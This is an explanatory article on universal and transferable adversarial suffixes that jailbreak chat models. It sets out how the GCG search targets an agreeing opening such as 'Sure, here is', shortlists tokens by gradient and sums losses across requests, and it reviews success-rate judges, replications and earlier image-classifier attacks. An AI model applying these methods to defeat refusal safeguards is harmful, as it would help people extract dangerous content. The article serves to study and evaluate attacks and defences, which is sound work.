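# Universal and transferable adversarial suffixes: what they show about the vulnerabilities of language models

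## What are universal and transferable adversarial suffixes, and what is in dispute?

An adversarial suffix is a short, usually unreadable string of text that makes a chat model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker finds the string with a computer search and pastes it after the harmful request. Some suffixes are universal, meaning they work on many different requests. Some are also transferable, meaning they work on models not used in the search, including commercial models whose inner workings are secret. The debate over what this means began with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presented a search method named Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

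If one string can switch off refusal for a wide range of requests, models may have only a few weaknesses, which developers could hope to find and fix. Or the main lesson may be that attacks take less effort, because an attacker can reuse one string for many requests and on many models. Comparing these interpretations requires terms that researchers do not all use in the same way.

### Refusal, and how a suffix gets around it

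A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A chat product inserts the user's message into a template, which puts the developer's instructions before the message and a few marker tokens that open the model's reply after it. The user controls only the message, so a suffix added to the request sits between the request and the start of the reply.

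Training on large amounts of internet text gives a model many abilities, some of them harmful. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people and on human preferences between answers. This makes refusal the likely reply to a harmful request, but need not erase what the model learned earlier. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the open model Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with no attack and an ordinary randomness setting. A second model scored the replies for refusal, detail and plausibility, and counted at least one success on half of the requests, although some replies were incoherent or off topic. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

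NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as an invented story that makes the harmful answer seem appropriate. An adversarial suffix leaves the request unchanged and adds tokens after it, chosen for their effect on the model, whether or not they mean anything to a reader.

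The search for those tokens usually needs white-box access, which means having the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which indicate how replacing one token with another would change the probability of a compliant reply. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, as with most commercial systems. Grey-box access covers the cases in between. An attacker with black-box access to a commercial model can still run the search on an open model, called the source model, and then try the finished suffix on the commercial one, called the target model.

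### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers report how well a suffix works as an attack success rate. In its simplest form, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define the rate for a suffix s as

ASR(s) = (requests on which s produces a jailbroken reply) ÷ (requests tried with s).

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, the method used to decide which replies count as jailbroken. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and compared three judges. One judge looked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, another was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and the third was the scoring model from their repeated-sampling test. For an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the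 phrase-matching judge gave an average success rate of 96.0% and the scoring model 2.7%. Part of the gap arose because 31 of 50 replies from one model only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but gives no help. The spread was smaller for GCG suffixes. Against Llama 2, the same suffixes scored 34%, 4% or 18%, depending on the judge. These disagreements don't show which judge is wrong, since the judges may measure different things, but they make a success rate hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

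The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself hasn't improved.

Measures of an attack's success should also subtract, or leave out, the requests that a model would have answered anyway. In the same study, the scoring model judged that Vicuna, an open model with weak refusal training, answered 24% of the requests with no attack and 34% with a GCG suffix. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the attacks to the computing power they had and did not set out to reproduce earlier scores, so these figures are weak evidence of what GCG can do at its strongest. Ball and colleagues left out requests that the model answered without an attack when they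 mapped which suffixes worked on which requests.

### Universality and transfer are two different fractions

NIST calls an attack universal if it affects a model on a range of separate queries, and transferable if it affects models other than the one on which it was found. Here, universality means the share of requests, including ones not used in the search, on which one suffix succeeds against a given model. Transfer means the share of requests on which a suffix succeeds against a model not used in the search. Terms vary between papers. Ball and colleagues, for example, call universality "intra-model transfer" and success on another model "inter-model transfer."

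An invented example shows how much the fractions can differ. Suppose a researcher runs a search three times on a source model, using only request 1 each time, and obtains suffixes A, B and C. She then tries each suffix with four requests on both the source model and one target model.

| Suffix | Requests answered by source model | Universality on source model | Requests answered by target model | Transfer to target model |
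|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | none | 0 of 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 4 | 2, 3 | 2 of 4 |

Suffix A is perfectly universal on the source model but fails on every other model. Suffix B works poorly on the source model but well on the target, which can happen when the target has weaker refusal training. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which resists attack fairly well, transferred better to the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of many jailbreak methods, also reports other kinds of attack that succeed more often on the target than on the source. Suffix C fails on the request used to find it but works on the rest, a pattern Ball and colleagues also saw in real suffixes.

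The table also shows how a summary can mislead. On the target model, no suffix breaks more than three of the four requests, but each request is broken by at least one suffix. A researcher who counts a request as broken when any of the three suffixes works would report 100%. That is a fair estimate of what an attacker with all three could do, but it overstates how universal any one of them is. The target rate is also an ambiguous measure of transfer. A suffix that broke only request 1 on both models would score 1 of 4 on the target, even though it worked equally well on both. Some researchers therefore divide the target rate by the source rate, which would give that suffix a ratio of 1 and suffix B a ratio of 3.

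In practice, suffixes vary widely in how universal they are. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made more than a thousand GCG suffixes on the small open model Gemma 2, each from a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on over 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. Suffixes that are both highly universal and highly transferable may be rare. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a batch of 100 suffixes in which one stood out as working across many requests. Because suffixes that were both universal and transferable were hard to find, the paper limits that part of its analysis to one suffix and one model.

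### The repair reading and the reuse reading

On the repair reading, universality suggests that models have few weaknesses and that many attacks exploit the same ones. A string that works on requests about fraud, weapons and libel probably acts on something common to all refusals, rather than something specific to each subject. If suffixes from separate searches act on the same thing, a developer who repairs it removes the whole class of attacks, including strings that nobody has found yet.

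In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) claim that adversarial attacks "share a universal mechanism". They argue that attacks as different as GCG suffixes and hand-written templates all weaken the model's signal along the refusal direction. This direction is the model's average internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. How strongly the model's activations point along it largely controls whether the model refuses. On their account, training a model to refuse even without this signal should therefore protect against all these attacks.

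A similar argument applies across models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested all 380 ordered pairs among 20 open models and found that a measure of similarity between two models strongly predicted whether jailbreaks transferred from one to the other. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether the transfer of jailbreaks from large models to small ones can serve as a defence.

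The repair reading leads to two testable predictions. First, successful suffixes should work through a shared cause inside the model, even when they look nothing alike. Second, if developers build a defence from some suffixes, it should also stop suffixes they have not seen.

The reuse reading emphasises how much attackers can do with a single discovery, which universality and transfer multiply. Finding a suffix takes computing power and some skill, but anyone can copy the resulting line of text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) raises the concern that people can optimise universal attacks on powerful open models and then use the same inputs on larger proprietary ones. NIST also identifies open models as a way into closed systems. The reuse reading predicts that one suffix will succeed widely and that new suffixes will keep appearing after each repair. It would be strong evidence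 against this reading if well-informed attackers searched hard after a repair and found nothing that worked broadly.

Experience with jailbreaks in general partly supports the second of those predictions. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, uses "universal jailbreak" more broadly, to mean a reusable recipe that gets harmful help out of a model over many exchanges. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference in expert effort at 40-fold, and also says that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The 10-minute result is significant because the team reused a public attack that it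 already knew. But a 40-fold rise in effort is also consistent with repairs doing some lasting good. And since these recipes are mostly not machine-found suffixes, they can only suggest what to expect of suffixes.

### Where the readings part: the level of the repair

Both readings can be true. A weakness that many requests and models share helps both attackers and defenders, because each needs to find it only once. Ben-Tov and colleagues observed that the more universal a suffix is, the more it crowds out the request's influence on the last tokens before the reply, and they used this finding for both attack and defense. They made suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases by encouraging this effect during the search. They also at least halved the attacks' success by suppressing it inside the model, with little loss of usefulness. The disagreement is over whether shared weaknesses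 help attackers or defenders more, which depends on the level at which a repair works.

At the lowest level, a developer who learns of a single suffix can block it or train the model to refuse when it appears. Zou and colleagues warned the affected companies before publication and expected their printed examples to stop working, but doubted that anyone knew how to deal with the underlying problem. Blocking strings one at a time is of limited use because a new run of the search produces a new string. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each model they studied, largely by restarting the search from different random seeds. Not all of them worked, but a list of known strings would have done little to stop those that did.

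The next level is a family of strings that share a feature. Many suffixes look like gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is under a language model. Such a filter can block new strings in the family. NIST notes that attackers can respond by requiring low perplexity in their search. Whether this makes attacks much harder is an empirical question.

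A repair aimed at the internal cause changes the model so that the mechanism by which a suffix produces compliance no longer works, whatever the string looks like. Yu and colleagues' training method attempts this. Such a repair would support the repair reading most strongly, because one change could cover strings of every appearance. It is also the hardest to establish, because the cause that researchers have identified may be only one of several.

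At any of these levels, the test relevant to the dispute is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A defence can stop every earlier suffix and still fail when someone searches for new ones against the repaired model.

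## What did earlier universal attacks on image and text classifiers show?

Researchers found universal attacks on image classifiers seven years before GCG. They also repaired a network and then attacked it again, an early version of the test that matters most for chat models. Several ideas about suffixes go back to this work, including that very different attacks can exploit the same weakness.

### One small change that works on most images

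An image classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "violin" or "abacus." Attackers already knew how to change the label by adding faint noise, but they had to compute new noise for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of noise that would work on nearly all images. Let x be an image, written as a list of d pixel values, and let k(x) be the label the classifier gives it. A vector v is a universal perturbation if

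‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The norm ‖v‖ measures the size of the change, and the limit ξ keeps it so small that people barely notice it. The probability is taken over natural images, so if δ is 0.2, v must change the labels of at least 80% of them.

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with a vector v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever an image keeps its label despite v, the method finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. They used 10,000 training images and limited the change in each pixel value to 10, on images whose largest value averaged about 250. They computed one vector for each of six networks and tested it on 50,000 new images. The vectors changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, a share known as the fooling rate. A vector computed from only 500 training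 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

### Why one vector can work on many images

The explanation in the 2016 paper concerns the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. For each image, the researchers computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal at that point.

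"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" took the normals to a classifier's decision boundary near many images, scaled them to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how much the normals lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the normals pointed in unrelated directions, the singular values would fall slowly. They fell quickly, which suggests that most of the normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

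An example with two-pixel images shows why this helps an attacker. Each perturbation is then an arrow in a plane. Three images each lie at distance 1 from a straight boundary, and a perturbation v changes an image's label when n · v, the component of v along the unit normal n to that image's boundary, exceeds 1.

| Image | Normal n | n · v for v = (1.3, 0) | n · v for v = (0, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
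| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.04 | −0.78 |

The squared singular values are 2.28 along the horizontal axis and 0.72 along the vertical one, so the horizontal direction accounts for 76% of the total. A horizontal arrow of length 1.3 changes all three labels, while a vertical arrow of the same length changes none. An arrow of that length in a random direction would change any given label about 22% of the time. A universal perturbation exists only if some direction has a positive component along every normal. If the three normals instead point 120 degrees apart, they sum to zero, so the three values of n · v also sum to zero, and no arrow of any length can push all three above 1.

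Real images have far more dimensions, about 150,000 here, and a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to change most labels, ten times their limit of 2,000. At that limit, random vectors fooled the network CaffeNet on only 10% of images. A random vector of the same length, drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular directions, fooled it on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace. The vector from their search reached 85%. The subspace therefore explains part of the effect, but the choice of direction within it also matters.

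### Curvature, and the limits of the geometric account

A year later, most of the same team concluded that the normals to the decision boundaries did not fully explain why universal perturbations work. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the boundaries are locally flat and their normals lie close to an m-dimensional subspace, a single vector with a length of order √m can fool the classifier on most inputs, provided the attacker may either add or subtract it. Random noise needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. But m is fairly large for deep networks, so the proven length is much greater than that of perturbations that succeed in practice.

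They therefore turned to the curvature of the boundary. In some directions the boundary bends around the input, so that a sideways step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat one. If many inputs share such directions, a short vector along one of them can change many labels. When the distance from each input to the boundary is 1 and the curvature is at least κ in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace, the required length is roughly

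1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ,

which shrinks as the curvature grows.

To test this, the researchers took a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and used 100 images to estimate the shared directions with the most curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. Random noise would have to be five times as long to do the same. Vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often, so the 2016 finding explains less on this network and dataset, though it still holds in part.

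The finding also depends on how developers train the network. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the subspace test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They collected perturbations made for individual images, computed the first five singular directions of that collection, and drew random vectors from them. These vectors fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images, but they fooled a second network on only 1.7% after adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks generated during training. The singular values also fell more slowly on the second network, so its weaknesses were no longer concentrated in a few directions.

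Gupta and colleagues describe boundaries in ordinary networks as largely linear, which seems to contradict the curvature account. But a flat surface fitted well for only 38 of the 81 boundaries they tested. The two views can also be reconciled, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, and universal perturbations lie in those few.

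Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the curvature conditions are hard to check in practice. They also point out that the proof guarantees a universal perturbation only inside a subspace that is suitably aligned with the model's gradients. Their own theory covers classifiers with two labels and uses quantities that researchers can estimate from held-out data. If f(x) is the classifier's score, with the boundary at zero, the margin f(x) ÷ ‖∇f(x)‖ approximates the distance from the input to the boundary. They prove that attacks confined to a subspace succeed often when many inputs have small margins and the subspace lines up with the gradients at those inputs. On this account, a developer could reduce a shared weakness either by moving the boundary away from typical inputs or by making the gradients less alike.

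### Repairing a network and attacking it again

In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their search on GoogLeNet five times, shuffling the training images differently each time, and found five different universal perturbations. The normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If a defence blocks one perturbation, an attacker can therefore find another that is nearly perpendicular to it. The five perturbations need not reflect five separate weaknesses, because they could all lie in one subspace, and a subspace of even a few dozen dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular vectors.

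They also tried to repair the network VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for it, added one to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes. They then searched for a new universal perturbation against the repaired network, and the fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the procedure on the repaired network gave a rate of 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The attack was adaptive because they searched again after each repair, and the repairs largely failed to stop it.

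The 2017 curvature paper's explanation is that training on ten perturbations makes the network robust in some directions, but attackers can still use other directions in the same curved subspace. Because the training leaves this shared source of the weakness in place, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that developers would need to suppress the subspace itself.

Later defences came closer to doing so. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) attribute the weak result of 2016 to training on a fixed pool of perturbations, from which the network could learn to resist only that pool. Newer methods generate universal perturbations during training, so that the attack changes as the network does. One such method took 20 times the computation of normal training. Another needed less because it updated the network and the perturbation together, and a later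 version with a separate perturbation for each class improved robustness by a large margin.

The drop from 36% to 1.7% on MNIST supports the same conclusion, since training removed the shared directions in that case. But Gupta and colleagues tested only random vectors from a subspace. They inferred that no single vector could often fool the retrained network, but did not report searching for a new one. They also note that adversarial training does not protect against perturbations larger than the limit used in training. This gap matters more for text, where perturbations have no natural size limit.

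### Why a perturbation also works on other networks

The vectors from 2016 also transferred between networks. A vector computed for one of the six networks fooled each of the other five on 39.2% to 74.0% of images. A vector's success on its own network was a poor guide to its success on the others. The vectors from VGG-16 and VGG-19, two networks of similar design, had the lowest fooling rates on their own networks (78.3% and 77.8%) but the highest average rates on the other five.

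One explanation for transfer is that different networks have overlapping adversarial subspaces, and a perturbation transfers when it lies in the overlap. Florian Tramèr and colleagues argued for this in 2017, in work on perturbations made for individual images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence for it with universal perturbations. They computed the curved subspace for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the two subspaces shared some directions far more closely than random subspaces would. VGG-16's decision boundaries were also mostly curved along a direction taken from CaffeNet's subspace.

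Another explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Separately trained networks learn many of the same patterns because the patterns are useful, so an attack on a shared pattern works on every network that learned it.

Research that Zhang and colleagues summarise fits the feature explanation. When researchers optimised a universal perturbation to make networks classify images as "sea lion," the noise contained shapes recognisable as a sea lion. The perturbation also dominated the network's prediction, while the image underneath acted like noise. Perturbations made for individual images did not have this effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a close parallel in chat models, where highly universal suffixes crowd out the request.

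The two explanations are compatible, since common features could cause the subspaces to overlap. If the overlap is an accident of training, it might be easy to remove. If it comes from features that the network uses to give correct answers, removing it could make the network less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis that reached this conclusion for image classifiers. Whether chat models face the same trade-off depends partly on whether similar internal representations explain why attacks transfer between them.

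### Universal triggers for text

Eric Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2019 with universal adversarial triggers, short sequences of tokens that make a model perform badly on almost any input. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so their search used gradients to choose which tokens to swap in, as GCG later did. Most triggers looked like nonsense. One made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text, and it also worked on GPT-2 models of other sizes.

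Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, repeated two of these experiments on newer models. They made triggers for DistilBERT, a small model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Adding five tokens reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative ones. Adding ten reduced accuracy below 2% on both. They also tried the GPT-2 trigger unchanged on OPT-350M, a model with about three times as many parameters as the GPT-2 they studied. The trigger again led to racist text.

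The second result comes from a single four-word trigger, and it depended on word order. Subhash and colleagues tried all 24 orders, and only six produced coherent racist text. They suggest that a trigger works like a vector that approximates the meaning of the text the attacker wants. Their evidence is that triggers lie close to the target text in the model's internal representations. Yet triggers built to promote conspiracy theories also lay close to sentences that opposed those theories, and sometimes produced such sentences. Since these triggers contain words about their topics, the closeness may reflect the shared subject and be weak evidence of why the attack works.

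More recent work has tried to find suffixes that disrupt several tasks at once. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025) attacked three language models with between 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models acted as classifiers: their answers were read by comparing the probabilities they gave to words such as "yes" and "no". The five tasks included judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and answering common-sense questions. During the search, each position in the suffix held a weighted blend of tokens, which could be adjusted smoothly. The method then chose the highest-scoring token for each position. It also barred the answer words from the suffix and corrected for any answer that the model would favour without seeing a question.

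The paper reports that one suffix of 4 to 10 tokens, trained on one model, lowers accuracy and confidence on the others too. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), replaces this search with trial and error guided by a reward, and reports better transfer than earlier triggers achieved. But some of the models had little accuracy to lose. Without an attack or worked examples, TinyLlama scored 45% on sentiment and 49% on yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would achieve, so the drop in accuracy is more informative for Qwen2, which scored 91% and 74% on the same tasks.

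### What carries over to chat models

The image results show that many dissimilar attacks can come from one shared weakness, so the variety of suffixes that GCG finds is not good evidence of many separate vulnerabilities. The text triggers show that the same kind of search can also succeed when the attacker has to choose whole tokens.

The geometry carries over less well to language models. A researcher can draw a random vector from a subspace and add it to any image, but most vectors do not correspond to any string of tokens. Even if harmful requests share a direction that would push a model towards compliance, an attacker must still find tokens that move the model in that direction. The refusal direction may be a counterpart to the shared subspace, but it lies in the model's activations, whereas the image subspace lies in the input. A suffix can influence it only through the computation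 that turns tokens into activations.

The size limit on image perturbations also has no obvious equivalent for suffixes. The limit ensures that a perturbed image of a violin still looks like a violin to a person, so the new label is clearly a mistake. It also gives defenders a definite set of changes to train against. A suffix is visible and can be as long as the model's input allows. Even with a fixed length of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, about 10⁹⁰ suffixes are possible, and developers have no measure of closeness to help them choose which ones to cover in a given round of training.

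An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, often to any other label, whereas an attack on a chat model has to produce a useful answer to the request. A string that only confuses the model would count as a success in most of the classifier experiments but would be useless to someone seeking harmful help.

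## How can one suffix work on many requests?

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. The model then writes the rest of the answer itself. Since much the same opening suits almost any request, an attacker can search for one suffix that produces it for all of them.

### The target is the opening of the reply

If the request is for a phishing email, the target is a phrase such as "Sure, here is a phishing email". Zou and colleagues turn this aim into a loss, a number that the search tries to make small. Let x be everything the model reads (template, request and suffix), and let y₁ to y_H be the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is the negative log probability of that opening:

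L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the opening has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole opening then has a probability of about 0.6% and a loss of 5.0, nearly all of which comes from the first token. If a better suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.5, the opening's probability rises to 32% and the loss falls to 1.1.

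A complete harmful answer would be a worse target than an opening. Many different answers would satisfy the request, and the model may assign the chosen one a low probability even when it would give another. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it can't guide a search for a universal suffix. An opening avoids both problems because the model computes each token from the text so far, and instructions usually follow an opening that introduces them. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode", which is their untested intuition for why the method works.

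The target can also be too short. If it were only the word "Sure", the search might find a suffix that replaces the request with a harmless one, such as telling a joke. The model would then begin with "Sure" without answering the original request. Zou and colleagues therefore use an opening that repeats the request.

### How the search chooses tokens

A ten-token suffix, with a vocabulary of 32,000, allows about 320,000 single-token replacements. Running the model on every one at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The gradient of the loss with respect to that list estimates whether putting each vocabulary token in that position would lower the loss.

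These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a much larger one. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements, computes the exact loss for each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new suffix.

Little of this was new. AutoPrompt, which Taylor Shin and colleagues published in 2020, also shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them exactly. But it tests replacements at only one position, chosen in advance, while GCG compares replacements across the whole suffix. This small change mattered a great deal on one of the two models that Zou and colleagues attacked.

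### Making one suffix serve many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests. If s is the suffix and x₁ to x_m are the requests, each with its own affirmative opening, the search minimises

L(x₁, s) + L(x₂, s) + … + L(x_m, s).

They sum the gradients in the same way, so the shortlist also depends on every request in the set. The invented losses below show how this changes the choice.

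| Replacement tested | Loss on request 1 | Loss on request 2 | Loss on request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (current suffix) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| A | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| B | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| C | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

An attacker who cared only about request 1 would choose A, which raises the probability of the affirmative opening from 5% to 61%. But A makes the model slightly less likely to agree to the other two requests. D is not the best choice for any single request, yet it has the lowest total loss and raises all three probabilities to between 20% and 25%. Adding log losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a near-zero probability on any one request adds a lot to the total. Even so, with 25 requests, a suffix could have a low total because it does very well on 24 of them, yet remain useless on the last.

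Over many steps, summing across requests should favour tokens that help regardless of subject, since a token that helps only with fraud adds little to the total when the other requests concern weapons or libel. The search for universal image perturbations worked on a similar principle. But summing isn't strictly necessary for suffixes, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request often works on others.

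### One suffix against a hundred new requests

Zou and colleagues created a set of harmful requests called AdvBench. To test whether one suffix could work on many requests, they optimised a single suffix for each model on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt reached 98% and 35%, respectively. Two other methods, which treat the choice of token as a continuous quantity during the search, never exceeded 6%. Both models are small and date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

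The suffixes worked almost as often on new requests as on the 25 used in the search, where they had succeeded on 100% for Vicuna and 88% for Llama 2, so their effect was clearly not specific to those 25. On Llama 2, the shared suffix even worked more often than suffixes tailored to single requests. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, only 56% succeeded. Perhaps a replacement that helps 25 requests at once is less likely to lead to a dead end than one that helps a single request. But with AutoPrompt, separate searches did better than the shared one, at 45% against 36%, so chance may account for some of the difference.

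Chance seems to play a large part. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with three suffixes per model. (They use "universal" in the title to mean transferable.) Their best suffixes succeeded on 93.3% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 59.7% for Llama 2, but the averages were 75.8% and 38.0%. The published 84% for Llama 2 is more than twice the average of the reruns. Meade and colleagues attribute this difference to the random selection of the 25 requests.

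AutoPrompt and GCG attacked Llama 2 with the same kind of objective, but AutoPrompt mostly missed the weakness that GCG found. A better search may therefore succeed where another has mostly failed. The same caution applies to any defence that appears to work because GCG fails against it.

### Near-duplicates in the test set

A test on new requests is informative only if the requests are really new. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, showed a language model without safety training five of them at a time, and had it write ten more in each round. This procedure tends to produce variations on a few themes. Meade and colleagues count 25 requests that contain the word "bomb". Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, count 24 out of 520 that ask for bomb-making instructions. By the second count, a random sample of 25 requests would include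 at least one of these about 70% of the time, and the remaining bomb requests would then be easy tests.

The repetition extends well beyond requests about bombs. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the requests in AdvBench are near-identical to others at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique. Because there is no agreed standard for how much similarity is too much, the paper applied the same measure to an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that nearly 94% were unique.

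Repetition can considerably inflate a suffix's measured universality. If 40 of 100 test requests closely resemble requests used in the search, and a suffix succeeds on all 40 and on half of the other 60, its reported success rate is 70%, although its rate on unfamiliar requests is only 50%. Repetition could also lower the result if the model refuses the repeated theme with unusual firmness.

Meade and colleagues ran a better test, using a 50-request subset of AdvBench that other researchers had chosen for variety. They searched for suffixes on half of it, then tried them on the other half and on four further collections, which included hate speech, tax fraud and questions about vaccination and immigration. They measured how many more requests the model answered with a suffix than without one. The results were clearest on four models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers.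 On these, suffixes that worked on the original requests also worked on most of the other collections, and they did better on the unseen half of AdvBench than on the half used to find them. The increase was smaller on one collection, possibly in part because it contains some harmless questions, such as where the Dutch live. Near-duplicates therefore can't explain all of the universality that Zou and colleagues reported. However, all the requests were of similar length, and Meade and colleagues note that suffixes may work less well on longer ones.

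Working suffixes were much harder to find for models that developers had trained further on human preferences. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, two of three suffixes produced no harmful replies, even to the requests used to find them.

### When the judge only looks for refusals

Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and say that judging this may require a human. Their automated check, which Meade and colleagues reused for the replication, only searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". It also searches for words such as "illegal", so a reply that gives full instructions and then mentions that they are illegal would count as a failure.

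The opposite error, counting a failed attack as a success, matters more for universality. In one example from Meade and colleagues, the request is for a way to steal from a shop without getting caught. The model begins its reply with "Sure" but then offers advice on how to avoid theft. The reply contains no apology, so phrase matching would probably count it as a success, as it did the useless translations described earlier. A suffix that drew such replies to every request would appear highly universal.

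StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, measures whether a reply would be useful to the person asking. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague reply with ratings of 2 and 3 would score 0.375. A refusal-phrase judge would call the same reply a complete success.

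To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's were 0.01 higher. Phrase matching's ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). One reason is that jailbreaks that reduce refusals also tend to make answers worse. Souly and colleagues showed this with a model that had no safety training and would answer without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The replies came from 17 methods, including translations and prompts collected from social media, so the 0.48 figure can't be used to estimate how much earlier work overstated GCG in particular.

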